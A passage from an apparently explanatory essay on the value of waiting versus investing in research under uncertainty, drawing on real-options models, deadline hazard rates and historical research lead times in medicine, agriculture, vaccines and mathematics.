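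If the firm builds now, it earns $200 this year and an average of $200 in every later year. That income is worth $2,200 today, so the factory has an expected profit of $600. By the usual test, the firm should build it.

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen. The income is then worth $3,300 next year, for a profit of $1,700. Allowing for the 50% chance and a year's interest, this is worth

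$$0.5 \times \frac{1{,}700}{1.1} \approx \$773$$

today. Waiting is therefore better by $173. The firm gives up $200 of income in the first year, but it saves $145 by paying for the factory later, and avoids an unprofitable factory, which is worth another $227. Put differently, a factory that costs $1,980 and can wait is as good for the firm as one that costs $1,600 and must be built today.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, extend this to a project whose value keeps changing. In the version with a fixed cost *I*, the firm should invest once the project's value *V* reaches

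$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,I, \qquad \beta = \frac12-\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}.$$

Here *r* is the interest rate, δ is the share of the project's value that the firm loses by waiting a year, and σ measures how much that value fluctuates each year.

| Yearly fluctuation (σ) | Yearly loss from waiting (δ) | Value at which to invest, with *r* = 4% |
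|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.4 times the cost |
| 20% | 4% | 2 times the cost |
| 40% | 4% | 3.7 times the cost |
| 20% | 10% | 1.3 times the cost |

McDonald and Siegel found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, a firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. The width of the foundation's interval is not in itself a reason to demand an even higher ratio, because the interval measures how little the foundation knows today, while σ in their model measures how much the project's value will visibly change in a year. An estimate with a 100,000-fold interval can be just as uncertain next year, in which case the foundation would learn nothing by waiting.

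### When waiting doesn't help

Suppose Dixit and Pindyck's firm can't find out the new price until it has built the factory. If it waits a year, it will make the same decision, but the $600 profit will arrive a year late and be worth only $545, so the firm loses $55. Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm has more than a 24% chance of learning the price during the year.

Research often resembles this second factory. The best evidence about whether a programme will work may come from starting it. A foundation that waits will learn something only if others are working on the problem, so if every funder waits, none of them will learn anything.

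Information can also arrive too late to be worth waiting for. Suppose someone else will eventually publish the programme's true benefit, and the foundation discounts both costs and benefits at 5% a year. With a prior spread of 1, the foundation can wait as long as necessary, because it wouldn't fund the programme now anyway. With a spread of 2, funding now gains $25.6 million on average, and knowing the benefit first would raise the average gain to $29.2 million. Waiting is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about 2.7 years. The wider prior gives the foundation less reason to wait, because delay puts off a larger expected gain.

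The case for waiting also fails when delay itself can't be undone, so waiting isn't always the cautious option. In Arrow and Fisher's example, waiting keeps both options open because people can develop the land later but can't restore it. Fencing off the last population of a rare plant is different, because the fence can be removed but the plant might die out while people study it. Quasi-option value then favours acting immediately. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 2000) discusses how climate policy involves both kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover, which favours waiting, but damage to the climate is also hard to reverse, which favours acting early.

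Opportunities can also disappear in more ordinary ways, such as a rival entering the widget market during the year. If this would make the factory worthless, a 22% chance of it is enough to cancel the firm's gain from waiting. With the wide prior, waiting one year for free and perfect information raises the foundation's expected gain from $25.6 million to $27.8 million, so an 8% chance of losing the opportunity during that year would cancel the difference.

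## How lead time changes the case for waiting

With the wide prior and money worth 5% a year, it was worthwhile for the foundation to wait up to 2.7 years for someone else to publish the programme's true benefit. That calculation left out the deadline. If the research takes 25 years, a foundation that waits two years will have its result in year 27, which may be too late for the result to be useful. The expected loss from the two-year delay depends on the lead time and on when the deadline is likely to fall.

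### What a year of delay costs

Suppose work starts in year *s* and has a lead time of *L* years. The result is worth *B* if it is ready before the deadline and nothing if it is late. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability, judged today, that the deadline falls after year *t*. The expected benefit of starting in year *s* is then

$$V(s) = B \times S(s+L).$$

The share of this benefit that disappears per year of delay is

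$$-\frac{V'(s)}{V(s)} = -\frac{S'(s+L)}{S(s+L)} = h(s+L).$$

Here *h* is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. Each year of delay therefore reduces the expected benefit by a fraction equal to the hazard rate when the result would be ready. Someone considering delaying a 25-year programme should estimate the hazard rate around year 25. The rate over the next year or two is easier to estimate, but it does not directly affect the fraction lost.

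The formula assumes that the lead time stays the same. If better tools shorten a programme started a year later by six months, the result is only six months late, and the delay loses about half as much value.

### Constant, rising and falling hazards

Economists use the term "timing risk" for uncertainty about when an event will happen. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo (2022), in *Timing Risk*, distinguish events that are sure to happen within the period a person is planning for, such as an inheritance from a parent, from events that may never happen, such as a cut in public pensions. The hazard, which is the chance that the event happens now if it hasn't already, can be constant or change over time. These differences determine whether a long lead time makes delay more or less harmful.

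With a constant hazard of 5% a year, *S*(*t*) is *e*<sup>−0.05*t*</sup>. A programme with a 5-year lead time has a 78% chance of finishing before the deadline, and one with a 25-year lead time has a 29% chance. The longer programme is worth much less, but a two-year delay reduces the value of both by the same proportion, 9.5%.

Now suppose the deadline is certain to fall within the next 30 years and is equally likely to fall in any of them. A two-year delay lowers each programme's chance of finishing in time by 2 in 30. The 5-year programme's chance falls from 25 in 30 to 23 in 30, a relative loss of 8%. The 25-year programme's chance falls from 5 in 30 to 3 in 30, a relative loss of 40%. The longer programme loses proportionally more because it finishes later, when the hazard (the chance that the deadline falls in a given year if it hasn't already) is higher.

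The hazard falls over time if people don't know how dangerous their situation is and learn from each year in which nothing happens. Suppose the true hazard is constant but unknown, and their probabilities for it follow an exponential distribution with an average of 5% a year. The chance that the deadline falls after year *t* is then 20/(20 + *t*), and the hazard is 1/(20 + *t*), which drops from 5% today to about 2% in year 25. If the deadline hasn't arrived by then, the true hazard is probably low, so another two years matter less.

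| Deadline | Lead time | Chance of finishing in time if work starts now | Chance after a two-year delay | Share of benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% hazard | 5 years | 78% | 70% | 9.5% |
| Constant 5% hazard | 25 years | 29% | 26% | 9.5% |
| Certain within 30 years | 5 years | 83% | 77% | 8% |
| Certain within 30 years | 25 years | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| Falling hazard | 5 years | 80% | 74% | 7.4% |
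| Falling hazard | 25 years | 44% | 43% | 4.3% |

Slow projects should start first if the deadline is known, but not always if it is uncertain. If the deadline falls in exactly 26 years, the 25-year programme has to start within a year, while the 5-year programme can wait 21 years. Suppose instead that the hazard is a constant 5%, both programmes are worth the same if they finish in time, and the foundation has staff to start only one now and the other in two years. The foundation should then start the short programme first, because the delay would lower its chance of success by 7.4 percentage points, compared with only 2.7 for the long one. With the 30-year deadline, the order makes no difference.

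Sometimes people learn the date of an event before it happens, as when a central bank announces a policy change in advance. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo treat this as a separate case. For research, a warning is useful only if it comes early enough to finish the work. If people always learn of the deadline ten years ahead, they can wait for the warning before starting the 5-year programme and still finish in time. They would have to start the 25-year programme at least 15 years before the warning.

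### When the lead time is uncertain

The foundation doesn't know whether its programme will take 5 years or 25. If both are equally likely, the chance of finishing in time is the average of the chances for each, which is 53% with the constant hazard. A programme certain to take 15 years has the same average lead time but only a 47% chance, because a lead time ten years shorter raises the chance more than one ten years longer lowers it.

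The same effect appears in models of firms, where interest takes the place of the hazard. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, study a firm that pays for a project at the start and earns nothing until it is complete. Demand grows at an average rate μ and the interest rate is *r*, so each year of construction lowers the value of the income by about *r* − μ. They show that an uncertain construction time τ is worth exactly as much to the firm as a certain one of

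$$\tau_c = -\frac{\ln E\left[e^{-(r-\mu)\tau}\right]}{r-\mu} \approx m - \frac{(r-\mu)\,v}{2},$$

where *m* is the average construction time and *v* is its variance. The approximation means that a firm can adjust for uncertainty using only the average and the variance of its past projects. With their example figures of 8% for interest and 2% for growth, an even chance of 5 or 25 years is as good as a certain 12.2 years. The firm should then invest when demand is about 16% lower than it would require for a project certain to take 15 years.

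This result compares construction times with the same average. But when people call a project's length uncertain, they often mean that it will probably overrun. Jeon and Nishihara mention the Finnish nuclear reactor Olkiluoto 3, whose construction began in 2005 and was due to finish in 2009 but took until 2022. A likely overrun raises the average construction time as well as the variance, and the higher average makes the project less attractive.

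The result also depends on value declining smoothly with time. Suppose the deadline is certain to fall in year 20. A programme that takes exactly 15 years will finish in time, but one that is equally likely to take 5 or 25 years has only an even chance of doing so, so uncertainty about the lead time halves the expected benefit.

When the lead time is uncertain, the share of expected benefit lost to delay is an average weighted by how much benefit each possible lead time contributes. With the 30-year deadline, a two-year delay loses 8% of the benefit if the lead time is 5 years and 40% if it is 25. If the two are equally likely, the overall loss is 13%, not the simple average of 24%, because the 5-year case supplies five-sixths of the expected benefit. If the programme might instead take 5 or 40 years, the loss is 8%, because the 40-year case contributes nothing. A risk that research will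 take far too long makes the programme less valuable, but it doesn't increase the share lost to delay.

### A free two-year study

Suppose someone offers the foundation a free study that will reveal the programme's true benefit after two years. The foundation can wait for the result before deciding, or start the programme now. Its estimate of the benefit already accounts for the chance that work begun today will finish too late, so the foundation only has to subtract the benefit it would lose by delaying further. These calculations leave out interest to isolate the effect of the deadline.

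If the delay loses a share *q* of the benefit, the foundation will fund the programme after the study only if (1 − *q*)*B* is more than $10 million, where *B* is now the benefit of starting today. Studying first is therefore worth

$$E\left[\max\big((1-q)B - 10,\ 0\big)\right] \text{ million dollars}.$$

| Share lost in two years | Prior spread 1: start now | Prior spread 1: study first | Prior spread 2: start now | Prior spread 2: study first |
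|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (30-year deadline, 5-year lead time) | −$0.9m | $2.6m | $25.6m | $26.5m |
| 9.5% (constant 5% hazard) | −$0.9m | $2.6m | $25.6m | $26.0m |
| 40% (30-year deadline, 25-year lead time) | −$0.9m | $1.1m | $25.6m | $16.0m |

With the narrow prior, the foundation should accept the study in every case, because it wouldn't fund the programme now. A good result is less likely to justify funding the programme when the delay loses more. The chance that the foundation goes on to fund it is 25% with the constant hazard and 13% with the 40% loss.

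With the wide prior, the expected benefit is $35.6 million, so a delay that loses 9.5% of it costs $3.4 million. The study saves $3.8 million by preventing bad investments, which leaves a gain of $0.4 million. If the delay loses 40% of the benefit, it costs $14.2 million and the study saves only $4.6 million, so the foundation should start now. Waiting for the study and starting now are equally good when the delay loses about 11% of the benefit, which happens at a lead time of about 11 years with the 30-year deadline.

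The gain of $0.4 million is too small to rely on, since an interest rate of 1% a year would remove it. The foundation is also unlikely to find a study that settles the question completely. The pilot project described earlier, with an error spread of 1, would be worth $25.0 million if it were free and took two years, which is slightly less than starting now. However, if the deadline arrived during the study, the foundation might notice and save its $10 million. This possibility adds less than $0.5 million to each of the values for studying first.

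The staff still have no good reason to prefer one prior spread between 1 and 2 over another. This doesn't matter if the hazard is constant, because the free study beats starting now across the whole range. If the delay loses 40% of the benefit, studying is better only at spreads below about 1.3. Maximin then favours the study, which has the higher worst-case value, $1.1 million. Minimax regret favours starting, because wrongly starting costs at most $2.0 million, while wrongly studying costs up to $9.6 million.

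A study can also speed up the work that follows it. With the 30-year deadline and the 25-year lead time, the foundation with the wide prior should accept a two-year study only if it would shorten the programme by at least about a year and a half.

### Firms whose projects take time to build

Economists have studied similar choices about building factories, mines and power stations, which earn nothing until they are complete. Their models generally have no deadline, but they show how a long construction time interacts with the option value of waiting.

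*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985; journal version 1987) concluded that construction time strengthens the case for waiting. Its example is a factory that costs $6 million. The firm can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years, but the firm can stop and restart at any time at no cost. The market value of a finished factory fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20% a year.

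They solve the problem backwards. When nothing is left to spend, the project is worth the market value of the factory. When a little is left, the firm compares spending it now with holding off. Repeating this comparison for each earlier stage gives a cut-off for every stage. The firm builds as fast as it can if the market value is above the cut-off and stops if it is below. In their main example, where each year's delay loses 6% of the factory's value and interest is 2%, the firm should start when a finished factory would sell for about $11 million. With $1 million left to spend, it should continue as long as the value is above $1.8 million. A firm that could build the factory instantly should do so at $8.6 million.

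Milne and Whalley (1996), in *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build*, explain where the difference between $8.6 million and $11 million comes from. They first consider a firm that can't stop once it has started. If construction takes *N* years, spending is *k* a year, interest is *r* and each year's delay loses a share δ of the value, the firm breaks even when the market value is

$$V_0 = \frac{k}{r}\left(1-e^{-rN}\right)e^{\delta N}.$$

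The first part is the cost of construction in today's money, and the last factor makes up for the income the firm misses while it builds. For Majd and Pindyck's factory, *V*<sub>0</sub> is $8.1 million, compared with $6 million if construction were instant. Milne and Whalley show that the firm should wait until the value reaches β/(β − 1) times *V*<sub>0</sub>, where β is the same as in McDonald and Siegel's formula in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*. That multiple, which is the margin for uncertainty, is 1.43 whether construction takes six years or no time. The longer project has a higher cut-off only because it needs a higher value to break even.

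Majd and Pindyck meant to describe a firm that can stop construction partway. Milne and Whalley found that the calculation left out one of the conditions for stopping at the best moment, which made the cut-offs too high. In the corrected model, a long construction time reduces how far above break-even a project's value must be before the firm should start. Suppose the project's value fluctuates by 50% a year, interest is 4%, and delay causes a 12% yearly loss. A firm that can't stop should wait until the project is worth 2.2 times the break-even value. A firm that can stop should wait for about 1.6 times if construction takes three years, and less than 1.1 times if it takes twelve. The firm that can stop gains less by waiting for news before it begins, because it doesn't have to commit the whole cost at the start and will see years of news before it pays most of it.

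### When uncertainty brings investment forward

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that a lag can also make uncertainty a reason to invest sooner. Suppose a factory makes one unit a year, which costs $150 to produce and sells for $200. If the factory could open immediately, waiting a year would cost $50 in profit, however uncertain later prices are.

If the factory takes eight years to build, delaying the start by a year means losing a year's profit eight years from now. Suppose the price by then is equally likely to be $300 or $100. At $300 the firm earns $150, and at $100 it closes the factory and earns nothing, so the average loss from delay is $75. If the price is instead equally likely to be $400 or zero, the average loss rises to $125, so more uncertainty makes delay more expensive.

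This result depends on the firm's ability to give up. If it had to keep producing at a loss, its average profit would be $50 in all these cases. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, makes the same point about Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, in which the firm can limit its losses by abandoning the project.

Majd and Pindyck's firm can stop building too, so this alone doesn't explain why the two models differ. They also differ in what fluctuates. In Majd and Pindyck's model, the market value of a finished factory fluctuates, and that value already includes the value of being able to close it. Greater uncertainty spreads out the market value without raising its average. In Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, the price of the product fluctuates, and greater uncertainty raises the average value of having a factory ready because the firm benefits from high prices and can avoid the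 worst of the low ones.

Uncertainty still gives Bar-Ilan and Strange's firm a reason to wait for news, so its overall effect depends on whether that reason outweighs the incentive to invest sooner. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, changed the model so that he could solve it exactly. He found that uncertainty always discourages investment when the lag is short, but that the relationship is an upside-down U when the lag is long enough. The working paper *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* specifies that the upside-down U describes the profit level at which the firm invests, so as uncertainty grows, the firm first demands a higher profit before investing, then a lower one. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which more uncertainty encourages investment.

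The effect can occur even without a way to abandon the project. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that faces uncertain demand and can't remove capacity once built. Spare capacity and unmet demand both cost money. When construction takes one year, more uncertainty makes the company build later and choose larger plants. When it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less effect, and it can make the company build slightly earlier and choose smaller plants. A company that can add capacity within a year can wait to see how demand changes, but one that needs eight years will face a long shortage if it underestimates demand.

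The usual result is that longer lags and more uncertainty both discourage investment. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, add that this result can reverse if the firm can recover enough of its money or the project's value grows fast enough.

Most studies of real firms find that uncertainty reduces investment, according to Jeon's review. Marmer and Slade (2018) found an exception in American copper mines, where more uncertainty went with more investment when projects took time to build. But when they fitted Bar-Ilan and Strange's model to the data, investment did not simply rise with uncertainty. Copper is a favourable case for the theory because its price is visible every day and mines take years to open.

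### What carries over to research

A research result that misses its deadline may be worth nothing, whereas a factory that opens two years late still earns money for decades. With a constant hazard, this difference barely changes the mathematics, because the hazard can be added to δ, the yearly loss from waiting. With the 30-year deadline, the yearly loss depends on the lead time, starting at 4% for a 5-year programme and 20% for a 25-year one. In McDonald and Siegel's formula, with interest at 4% and fluctuations of 20% a year, a 4% loss means waiting until a project is worth twice its cost, and a 20% loss means waiting only until it is worth 1.1 times its cost. These multiples are rough and probably too high, because the formula assumes a constant loss and this one grows every year.

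The models also assume that a firm can see prices or market values change while it waits, but an unfinished cure has no daily market price. Eberly, an economist at Northwestern University, gives the example of drug trials, where a company learns only by investing. The company can abandon the drug if the trials fail and continue if they succeed, so investing sooner produces information that makes the option to abandon more valuable. Eberly suggests this helps explain why investment by research-intensive firms rises and falls less with the economy. Jeon and Nishihara also cite a British survey in which uncertainty was associated with higher investment in industries that spend heavily on research and advertising.

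Bar-Ilan and Strange's argument from abandonment would justify raising the foundation's estimate only if the foundation could stop the research partway and save some of its $10 million. The argument seems to fit research well, because people can usually ignore a useless result, while the benefit of a very useful one may have no limit. But the estimate already gives useless results a benefit close to zero and counts very large benefits in full.

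Rivals further complicate the decision to wait, especially when nobody can see how their work is going. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study firms competing to be first with an innovation when results arrive only after a delay, a subject they think economists have largely overlooked. One of their examples is the New Horizons space probe, which left Earth in 2006 and passed Pluto in 2015. Someone waiting for its findings about Pluto would have received none for nine years, and their absence would not have been evidence of failure.

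Some results also can't be used before a certain date. Jeon considers a firm whose product is illegal until the government changes the law. If the firm can produce it immediately, it has no reason to invest before the law changes. If development takes several years, it may be best to invest while the product is still illegal, so that the product is ready when the ban ends. The same would be true of a vaccine that has to wait for a new delivery method. If that method will take 20 years, a 5-year vaccine programme can wait 15 years without delaying first use, but a 25-year programme would finish five years after the method is ready even if it started now.

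## How long research takes in practice

The foundation has been assuming that its programme will take either 5 or 25 years. Past research has taken anywhere from a few years to more than half a century. Much of the variation comes from differences in when the people measuring the research counted it as starting and ending.

### From discovery to treatment

In 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked at 32 medical treatments. Each had at least one study, published between 1990 and 2004, that claimed the treatment worked and went on to receive 1,000 or more citations. According to the method quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, they measured the time from the first publication or patent on how to prepare, isolate or synthesise the treatment to the first highly cited article claiming a benefit. The median was 24 years, and the middle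 half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, their 90% interval runs from about 6 years to about 100.

The median combines treatments whose benefits held up or went unchallenged, which took about 17 years, with treatments that later studies wholly or partly refuted, which took 44. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before observational studies in the 1990s claimed that it greatly improved survival. Nobody spent those decades working towards the claim, so 17 years is a better guide for funders to how long research takes. Even that figure comes from an unusual sample. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) points out that the citation threshold favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases, and that it left out bone marrow transplants and the main antibody drugs for cancer.

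Policy documents often quote 17 years as the delay between health research and its adoption. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found that few were comparable, because they measured different things between different points. A group of them nevertheless gave an average of about 17 years from the start of research to some kind of adoption.

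Times are shorter when measured over only part of the same path. Klein and colleagues cite a median of 7.3 years from a drug's first human trial to its authorisation. Grant, Cottrell and colleagues found that the papers cited in 15 British guidelines had a median age of eight years (*Evaluating “payback” on biomedical research from papers cited in clinical guidelines*, 2000).

*How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) divides the development of seven interventions into stages. It measures the time from when somebody defined the intervention and chose it for testing to when Britain began a national effort to introduce it. The figures below are in years, and some of the dates behind them are estimates.

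| Intervention | Discovery to first large trial (for the last four, to first human research) | To first research review | To national policy | To wide introduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug | 6 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for swollen abdominal arteries | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
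| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Early treatment of schizophrenia | 6 | reviews came later | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Smoking bans, from the first evidence on passive smoking | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |

The median total is 26 years. The two drugs and the screening programme each reached a large trial within 11 years of discovery, then took another 9 to 19 years to become national policy. Some of that wait had little to do with research. The body that writes clinical guidelines for the British health service didn't exist until 1999, and olanzapine was on sale well before the guideline recommended it. A foundation that only needs doctors to be able to prescribe a drug should use a shorter lead time than these totals.

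The starting dates are also partly arbitrary, as Hanney and colleagues acknowledge. Their history of olanzapine covers 28 years if it includes the early research, but 20 if it starts at "discovery". For smoking, the count could also start at the first evidence that it causes illness. After that evidence, it took 26 years to ban television advertising and 54 to ban advertising more widely.

### From research spending to bigger harvests

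Agricultural economists approach the question from the other end. They don't follow individual discoveries. They look at how much a country's farms produce from a given amount of land, labour and other inputs, and ask which earlier years of research spending best explain the changes. They combine past spending into a stock of knowledge,

$$K_t = \sum_{k=0}^{n} w_k R_{t-k},$$

where $R_{t-k}$ is what was spent *k* years before year *t*, and the weight $w_k$ is how much that spending still contributes. The weights show when research pays off.

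In *Research Lags Revisited*, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan (2008) estimate how agricultural research spending affected productivity in 48 American states, using spending data since 1890 and productivity data from 1949 to 2002. In their preferred model, the effect of a year's spending peaks after 24 years, is mostly over after 35 and ends after 50. These lags include the years farmers take to adopt an innovation. Breeding a new crop variety takes about 5 to 10 years, and the average American wheat variety in use is about 10 years old, so the typical benefit already comes 15 to 25 years after the research began.

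Hybrid corn took longer. The American plant breeder Donald Jones suggested a practical way to produce the seed in 1918. Farmers in Iowa began planting it in the early 1930s, and adoption across the country levelled off about 40 years after the applied research began.

The 24-year peak is less certain than the general finding that the lag is long. When the same researchers changed the model's mathematical form, the peak moved to year 13, but that version fitted the data less well. Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, again prefer a 50-year lag, but two of the three also worked on the earlier study, and both studies use American farm data. Two economists separately estimated that public research has its main effect after 15 to 25 years and private research after 5 to 10, as reported by UW–Madison CALS, the University of Wisconsin's agricultural college.

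Studies of research in other industries, by contrast, usually assume that research has its full effect in the year the money is spent. The effect then typically declines by 15% a year, so less than half is left after five years. Alston and colleagues consider this implausible even for applied industrial work, because it leaves no time to do the research, develop a product or persuade anyone to use it. Wang and colleagues tested such models on the farm data and rejected them. An analyst who uses such a model to value a research programme is assuming a lead time of zero, perhaps without realising it.

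### Eleven months or thirty years

The COVID-19 vaccines seem to show that research can go much faster. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, published while people were still waiting for a vaccine, asked whether the usual 17 years could shrink to 17 months.

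The vaccine's designers started with several problems already solved. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 1990, researchers showed that mice injected with mRNA make the protein it encodes. But injected mRNA also causes inflammation, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman didn't show until 2005 that changing one of its building blocks largely prevents this. To protect the mRNA on its way into cells, the vaccine wraps it in tiny particles of fat, a method already used in a drug that American regulators approved in 2018.

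The designers also knew which protein to use. Coronaviruses enter cells with a spike protein, which changes shape as they enter. A vaccine works better if it contains the spike in its original shape. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus, reported in 2017 that two small changes to the protein hold it in that shape, so in January 2020 designers could make the same changes to the new virus's spike as soon as they had its sequence. The American company Moderna, which was developing a similar vaccine, injected its first volunteer on 16 March.

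The lead time for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 was 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, 15 years from Karikó and Weissman's 2005 result, or 30 years from the 1990 experiment on mice. The 11-month figure was the relevant one for a government deciding in January 2020 whether to fund a vaccine, but someone deciding in 1990 whether to fund mRNA research faced a 30-year wait and couldn't have known that a pandemic would make the work so valuable.

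Money and urgency shortened the final stretch to 11 months by allowing stages to overlap. Companies usually wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020, governments ordered vaccine doses before the trials had finished, manufacturers started production early, and regulators reviewed data as it came in.

Overlapping stages costs more than running them in sequence. Suppose a factory costs $100 million and a vaccine has a one in five chance of passing its trial. A company that waits for the result will spend an average of $20 million on the factory, while one that builds immediately will spend the full $100 million. For an extra $80 million on average, the company avoids having to wait for the factory to be built after a successful trial. That is clearly worth it in a pandemic, but few research programmes have benefits large enough to justify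 overlapping every stage.

### What extra money cannot shorten

The vaccine trials were fast partly because so many people were catching the disease. The main Pfizer–BioNTech trial had about 44,000 volunteers, and its final analysis counted how many of the 170 who fell ill had received the vaccine and how many the placebo. A trial twice as large would have reached 170 cases in roughly half the time, so spending more could have shortened this part of the research. But a larger trial could not have shortened the three weeks each volunteer had to wait between doses, or the two months or so of safety data that American regulators wanted after the second dose.

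Most research has some steps that people can share out and others that have to follow one another. If the steps in sequence take *A* years, and the rest would take one team *B* years, then *n* teams need at least

$$T = A + \frac{B}{n}$$

years. Suppose the foundation's 25-year programme has 15 years of sequential work and 10 years that can be divided. A second team would shorten it to 20 years, and four teams would shorten it to 17.5. A hundred teams would still need slightly more than 15. The number of stages that have to follow one another is the programme's *serial depth*, and funders who want to go below that 15-year limit need a way to shorten the stages themselves.

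Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat in Mexico from the 1940s, sped up his work by growing two generations a year. Breeders cross two plants, grow the seeds, select the best offspring and cross those, and at the time they could do this once per growing season. Borlaug planted in November at sea level in the north-west, harvested in May, and immediately replanted the selected seeds in the highlands near Toluca, where they were ready by November. More fields would have let him try more crosses each year, but he would still have had to wait for the next season. Alston and colleagues report that the second generation each year cut the time to develop a variety from about ten years to five. The new varieties also grew well in a wider range of places, because they had to survive at both sites.

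Shortages of trained people are another limit. Hanney and colleagues describe how the British health service couldn't offer cognitive behavioural therapy widely because it had too few therapists. The government helped by paying to train more, but training also takes time.

Regulators can speed up research by accepting weaker evidence. They let companies apply for approval of almost all AIDS drugs without completing large trials, and a study cited by Hanney and colleagues found that drugs for HIV and AIDS had the shortest development times. Accepting weaker evidence can be worthwhile when patients would otherwise die. It would have made less sense for artery screening, which leads some healthy men to have dangerous surgery for swellings that would never have burst. Researchers needed a long trial to find out whether screening saved more men than it harmed.

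Other delays serve no purpose. Hanney and colleagues found more of these delays in early research than in later stages, including in the early work on amlodipine and on both uses of cognitive behavioural therapy. Sometimes a promising idea waited in a queue for money or approval. They add that what looks like neglect in hindsight may have been reasonable at the time, since nobody knew which of the queued ideas would work. More funding can shorten the queue, but the funder also has to pay for the ideas that fail.

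The value of faster research is better documented than its cost. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* reports that the health gains from British heart disease research were equivalent to a yearly return of 9% if the lag was 17 years, 13% if it was 10, and 6% if it was 25. At 9% a year, a benefit that arrives seven years earlier is worth about 1.8 times as much, so a funder who requires that return could pay up to 80% more for the same research if the extra money shortened the lag from 17 years to 10. Whether extra money would shorten it that much depends on how much of those seven years is spent in queues and how much in trials.

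### Research that never finished

Most of the medical figures describe treatments that reached patients, or at least became famous. They show how long successful research took, but they can't be used to estimate how often research succeeds.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in leading basic science journals, all of which claimed that their findings could lead to a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 had led to a published randomised trial, 19 to a trial with a favourable result, and 5 to a licensed treatment. Only one of the five treatments was in extensive use. Findings that hadn't led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to do so later.

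Findings moved into human trials about eight times as fast when one of the authors worked in industry. Company money may have sped them up, but companies also choose findings that are already close to becoming products, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each matters.

Leaving out unfinished projects can also make research look faster than it is. Suppose ten projects begin in the same year. Two finish after 5 years, one finishes after 15, and the other seven are still going after 20. The three finished projects took 8.3 years on average, but the other seven will take more than 20 years, if they finish at all.

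Studies that trace science into patents can understate how long research takes, because they miss citations that haven't happened yet. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) describes 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. The average gap between a paper and its first citation in a patent application was 3.7 years, but only 40% of the projects had been cited in any patent. The later projects had only a few years to be cited, so any longer gaps couldn't yet appear in the data. In clean energy, *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* finds that the average gap has grown from about five years to about eight since the 1980s. A patent application also comes much earlier than a product in use.

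In mathematics, it is possible to count unfinished work because people keep lists of open conjectures. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, from a list made in 2014 and updated in 2020. It applies a method called a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which calculates, for each age, the share of conjectures still open at that age that were solved then. A conjecture that has been open for 60 years counts as unsolved for those 60 years and then drops out of the calculation.

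The results closely fit a model in which a conjecture has a constant chance of being solved each year, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, a conjecture has a 14% chance of being solved in the next 25 years, whether it is new or has been open for a century. Bergal warns that the sample may be biased, because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and hard problems are more likely to become famous. Because of the second bias, 117 years is probably much too long for an ordinary research question.

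The figure may also be out of date. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had made ten mathematical advances. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), they included solutions to three of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Successes like these are subject to the same selection as successful drugs. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI models as good at finding the easy problems in long lists, and cautioned that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures. Faster progress on easy problems doesn't show how much sooner a particular hard one will be solved.

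The foundation's 5-year lead time is optimistic but possible if its programme begins with a treatment that is ready for human trials. Its 25-year lead time is more realistic if the programme begins with a promising laboratory result, and it applies only if the research succeeds. Only about one in twenty of the promising findings from 1979 to 1983 had led to a licensed treatment two decades later. The foundation's model should therefore take its chance of success and its lead time from projects at the same stage. Combining the success rate of drugs already in trials with the low cost of an early laboratory project would make the programme look far better than it is.

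## Starting early when the difficulty and the date are unknown

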